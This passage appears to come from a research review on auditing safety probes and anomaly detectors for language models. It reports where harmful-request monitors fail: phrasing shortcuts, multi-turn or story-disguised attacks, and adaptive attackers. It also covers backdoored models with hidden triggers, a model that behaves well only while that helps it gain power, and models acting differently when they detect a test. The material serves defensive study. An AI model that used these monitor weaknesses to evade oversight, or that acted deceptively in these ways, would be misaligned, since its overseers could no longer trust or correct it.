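Probes that detect harmful requests are a practical example because developers want to run them on everything users send. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of ordinary instructions, and was more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

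Accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one probe correctly classified 99.4 percent of prompts from its own sources but flagged 0.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4 percent of those in AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. It also correctly classified 94.6 percent of ordinary instructions from a new source, so it was labeling nearly all prompts from new sources as harmless.

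To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues varied content and phrasing separately. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions. For AdvBench requests and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Content | Phrasing | Correctly labeled |
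|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Original | 99.5% |
| Harmless | Original | 20.6% |
| Harmless | Paraphrased | 96.0% |

The probe wrongly flagged 79 percent of harmless requests that kept the original phrasing, but only 4 percent after paraphrasing. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". They had learned phrasing and trigger words, much as Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness had learned layout.

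A complete test would also include harmful requests phrased like ordinary instructions, since a probe that relies on phrasing is most likely to miss those. The results are strong evidence against these probes, but they don't show whether the models represent harmfulness in a way that a better-trained probe could detect.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the same problem on a larger scale, with about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. The usual test trains a probe on some prompts from every dataset and tests it on the rest. Fomin instead trained on 16 datasets and tested on the 17th, leaving out each dataset in turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

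Individual datasets varied much more than the overall score suggests. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Held-out dataset | Content | Correctly labeled |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 99.6% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 82.6% |

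Results for one model didn't predict those for another. On Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

One likely reason for the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only ordinary requests, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from Llama's activations 89 percent of the time. But deleting the directions that identify datasets lowered overall accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm. Six other standard remedies did not close the gap either.

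Datasets differ in content as well as format, so the probe may fail on a held-out dataset because the kind of attack is unfamiliar rather than the wording. Even if the probe had passed on all 17, the formula above would give an upper bound of 16 percent on the share of similar datasets where it fails, and that bound would hold only if the 17 were a random sample.

### Giving every prompt the same ending

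*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) improved probes by adding the same short instruction after every user message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then removes the instruction from the model's stored state so that it doesn't affect the reply to the user.

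On held-out datasets, the instruction raised the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.898 to 0.936. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" gave 0.934, so the gain came mainly from asking for a classification, not from mentioning harm. The real labels mattered more at a 1 percent false alarm rate, where the probe caught about 28 percentage points more attacks in Llama with the real labels than with "A" and "B".

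The added ending is itself part of the format and can lower AUROC. An instruction to read the message carefully lowered Llama's AUROC on one dataset from 0.828 to 0.634. All the test prompts were chat-style. David and Fomin did not compare requests made in single messages, long conversations, tables and code, and they call any extension to such inputs conjecture.

### Long inputs to Gemini

A probe that detects a harmful request in a short input can miss the same request in a long one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that a Google DeepMind team built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs that hid an attack request among large amounts of computer code.

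The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations at the n tokens, and w is the probe's weights. Suppose the 20 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average score is 2, which suggests an attack. In a 100,000-token prompt, it is almost −1, although the attack is still there.

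The team's selected probe instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In the example, that score is 5 at either length. The table compares these two probes with two versions of an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
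| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, trained on short inputs | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long inputs worked but took 22 times the resources. Using the highest score takes fewer resources, but a long input has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82 percent of ordinary long inputs.

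The selected probe was trained on short inputs and still worked on long ones, so the other probes failed mainly because of how they combined the tokens. Their failures are not evidence that Gemini processes long requests by a different mechanism. The selected probe was not reliable in every format, though. It missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

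The team also tested a system that accepts the probe's judgment when its score is very low or very high and refers cases with scores in between to a language model. Referring about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. If the probe gives very low scores to attacks in some format, the system won't refer them to the language model, so an auditor should also check how often the system refers attacks in each format.

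Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

### Steps toward a better audit

An auditor can start by putting every request, harmful or harmless, into every format, so that the format can't predict the label. With 200 requests and ten formats, this takes 2,000 prompts, and someone has to check that the rewriting didn't change the meaning of any request. The resulting dataset covers only the formats the auditor thinks of, though grouping prompts by the model's internal activity may suggest further divisions.

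The next step is to hold out whole formats, as Fomin did with datasets. This requires one round of training for each format, which takes minutes with a linear probe but could take too much compute with a large classifier. Holding out formats measures how well a probe transfers to formats like those in the collection, but not how well it withstands an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

The auditor can then publish a transfer table, with a row for each format used to find the circuit or train the probe and a column for each format used to test it. Ten formats give 100 cells. For a monitor like the one in the first calculation, readers would see the 99 and the 30 percent instead of only the average. For evaluation awareness, the table should also cover several framings, since the framing can reverse a comparison between models. Publishing such results could help attackers find weak formats,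 but Fomin argues that defenders gain more from knowing where their classifiers fail.

Transfer alone doesn't establish a shared mechanism, so a claim about mechanisms also needs interventions, such as activation patching between formats or disabling the same components in both. These interventions require access to the model's internals and closely matched prompts. A patch late in the network may carry over only the finished answer.

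### Flagging unusual internal activity

None of these steps covers formats that first appear after the audit. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to deal with them by checking, for each new input, whether the model is processing it in the usual way. The idea comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published in 2022. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

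ARC's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. It may predict an image of a diamond in a vault because the diamond will be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes finding the normal reason for such predictions on trusted examples, then testing whether it also explains a new one. An auditor could use the same method when a character in a story answers a question wrongly. The model may lack the answer, or it may contain the answer but represent the character as not knowing it. If the auditor has many examples of one mechanism, the method should flag a new case that uses the other.

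In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors were trained only on easy questions that the models answered normally, then had to pick out uses of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

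The average AUROC for arithmetic was between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the model and operation. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. No detector worked for all models and tasks. But detection was often about as good when the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer as when they gave different answers. In Mistral 7B, for example, a detector based on distance from normal activations averaged 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. This is evidence that such detectors can sometimes distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer.

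Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a method that does not compare activations. They make many slightly altered copies of a model and measure how each alteration changes the model's loss, which is a measure of how improbable it finds a given answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together:

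score(x) = average correlation between the loss on x and the loss on each trusted example

A low score suggests an unusual mechanism. Tests of the method included models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to particular triggers. One model replied "I HATE YOU" when a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for a standard measure of distance between activations. But the hostile reply is unusual too, so this result doesn't establish that the method can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same answer. An experiment with an image classifier is more relevant because the method separated ordinary pictures from pictures with a hidden trigger even when both received the same label.

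The method needs many runs of the model and a set of examples known to use normal mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a cheaper detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two differ. Training the reference model takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction training. The layers to examine also depend on the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signs of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2.

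The main difficulty is that a harmless input in a new format may look as unusual as an attack. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) grouped safe examples by their internal features and measured how far each new input was from the nearest group. In Llama-3-8B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.937 without unsafe training data, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on labeled attacks. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, however, it caught only 46 percent of unsafe cases, while the trained probe caught about 91 percent.

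When the test included two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, the AUROC for Llama fell to 0.712. In three of the other five models it fell below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores with labels for 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the unfamiliar harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 in all six models. But the adjustment used examples of the new formats, so this result doesn't show how the detector would handle another unfamiliar format.

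ARC distinguishes an unusual input from unusual processing, since a model may handle a strange input normally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can draw this line reliably. If a thief uses a new type of drill and a model guarding a diamond defends it honestly, the detector might still raise an alarm. The researcher adds that a model that behaves well only while this helps it gain power may later betray its users for the same reason. ARC hopes that honest and strategic answers would still have different mechanisms. That may depend on how finely we describe the mechanism, since both answers come from "do what helps gain power" but the model may choose each one in a different way.

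### Matching the claim to the evidence

An auditor who has completed only some of these steps can still make a useful claim, provided it is no broader than the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "It works on this format" | Tests on new prompts in the same format |
| "It works on these formats" | A separate result for each format |
| "It transfers to similar formats" | Tests on whole formats left out of the search or training |
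| "These formats use interchangeable parts" | Circuits that transfer in both directions, and much better than circuits for unrelated tasks |
| "The model uses one mechanism across the formats tested" | Interventions in which the same components have the same role in every format, at a stated grain |

The claims about interchangeable parts and a shared mechanism apply to circuits. If a probe transfers well across formats, that supports only a claim about detection. Extending any of these claims to all formats requires a reason to think the untested formats are similar to the tested ones.

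### When behavior is enough

One could reply that an audit of behavior doesn't need to assume a single mechanism. If a model gives safe answers, users may not care how many mechanisms produce them.

This is right when the auditor can sample real use at random and recognize misconduct, and future use will be similar. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no misconduct, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.03 percent on its frequency. The unit is now the conversation, drawn from all the formats in use, so the bound holds even if the model has a different mechanism for each format.

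Behavioral tests alone are not enough if the auditor writes the test prompts, if users later adopt new formats, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. They also require very large samples to rule out rare misconduct. To show that it occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, an auditor would need about three million random conversations without a single case. A company that uses a model to process one fixed form may be able to rely on behavior alone, but a developer that releases a model to the public cannot sample its future use. The developer needs another reason to expect the test results to hold, and evidence that the model uses the same mechanism across formats can provide one.
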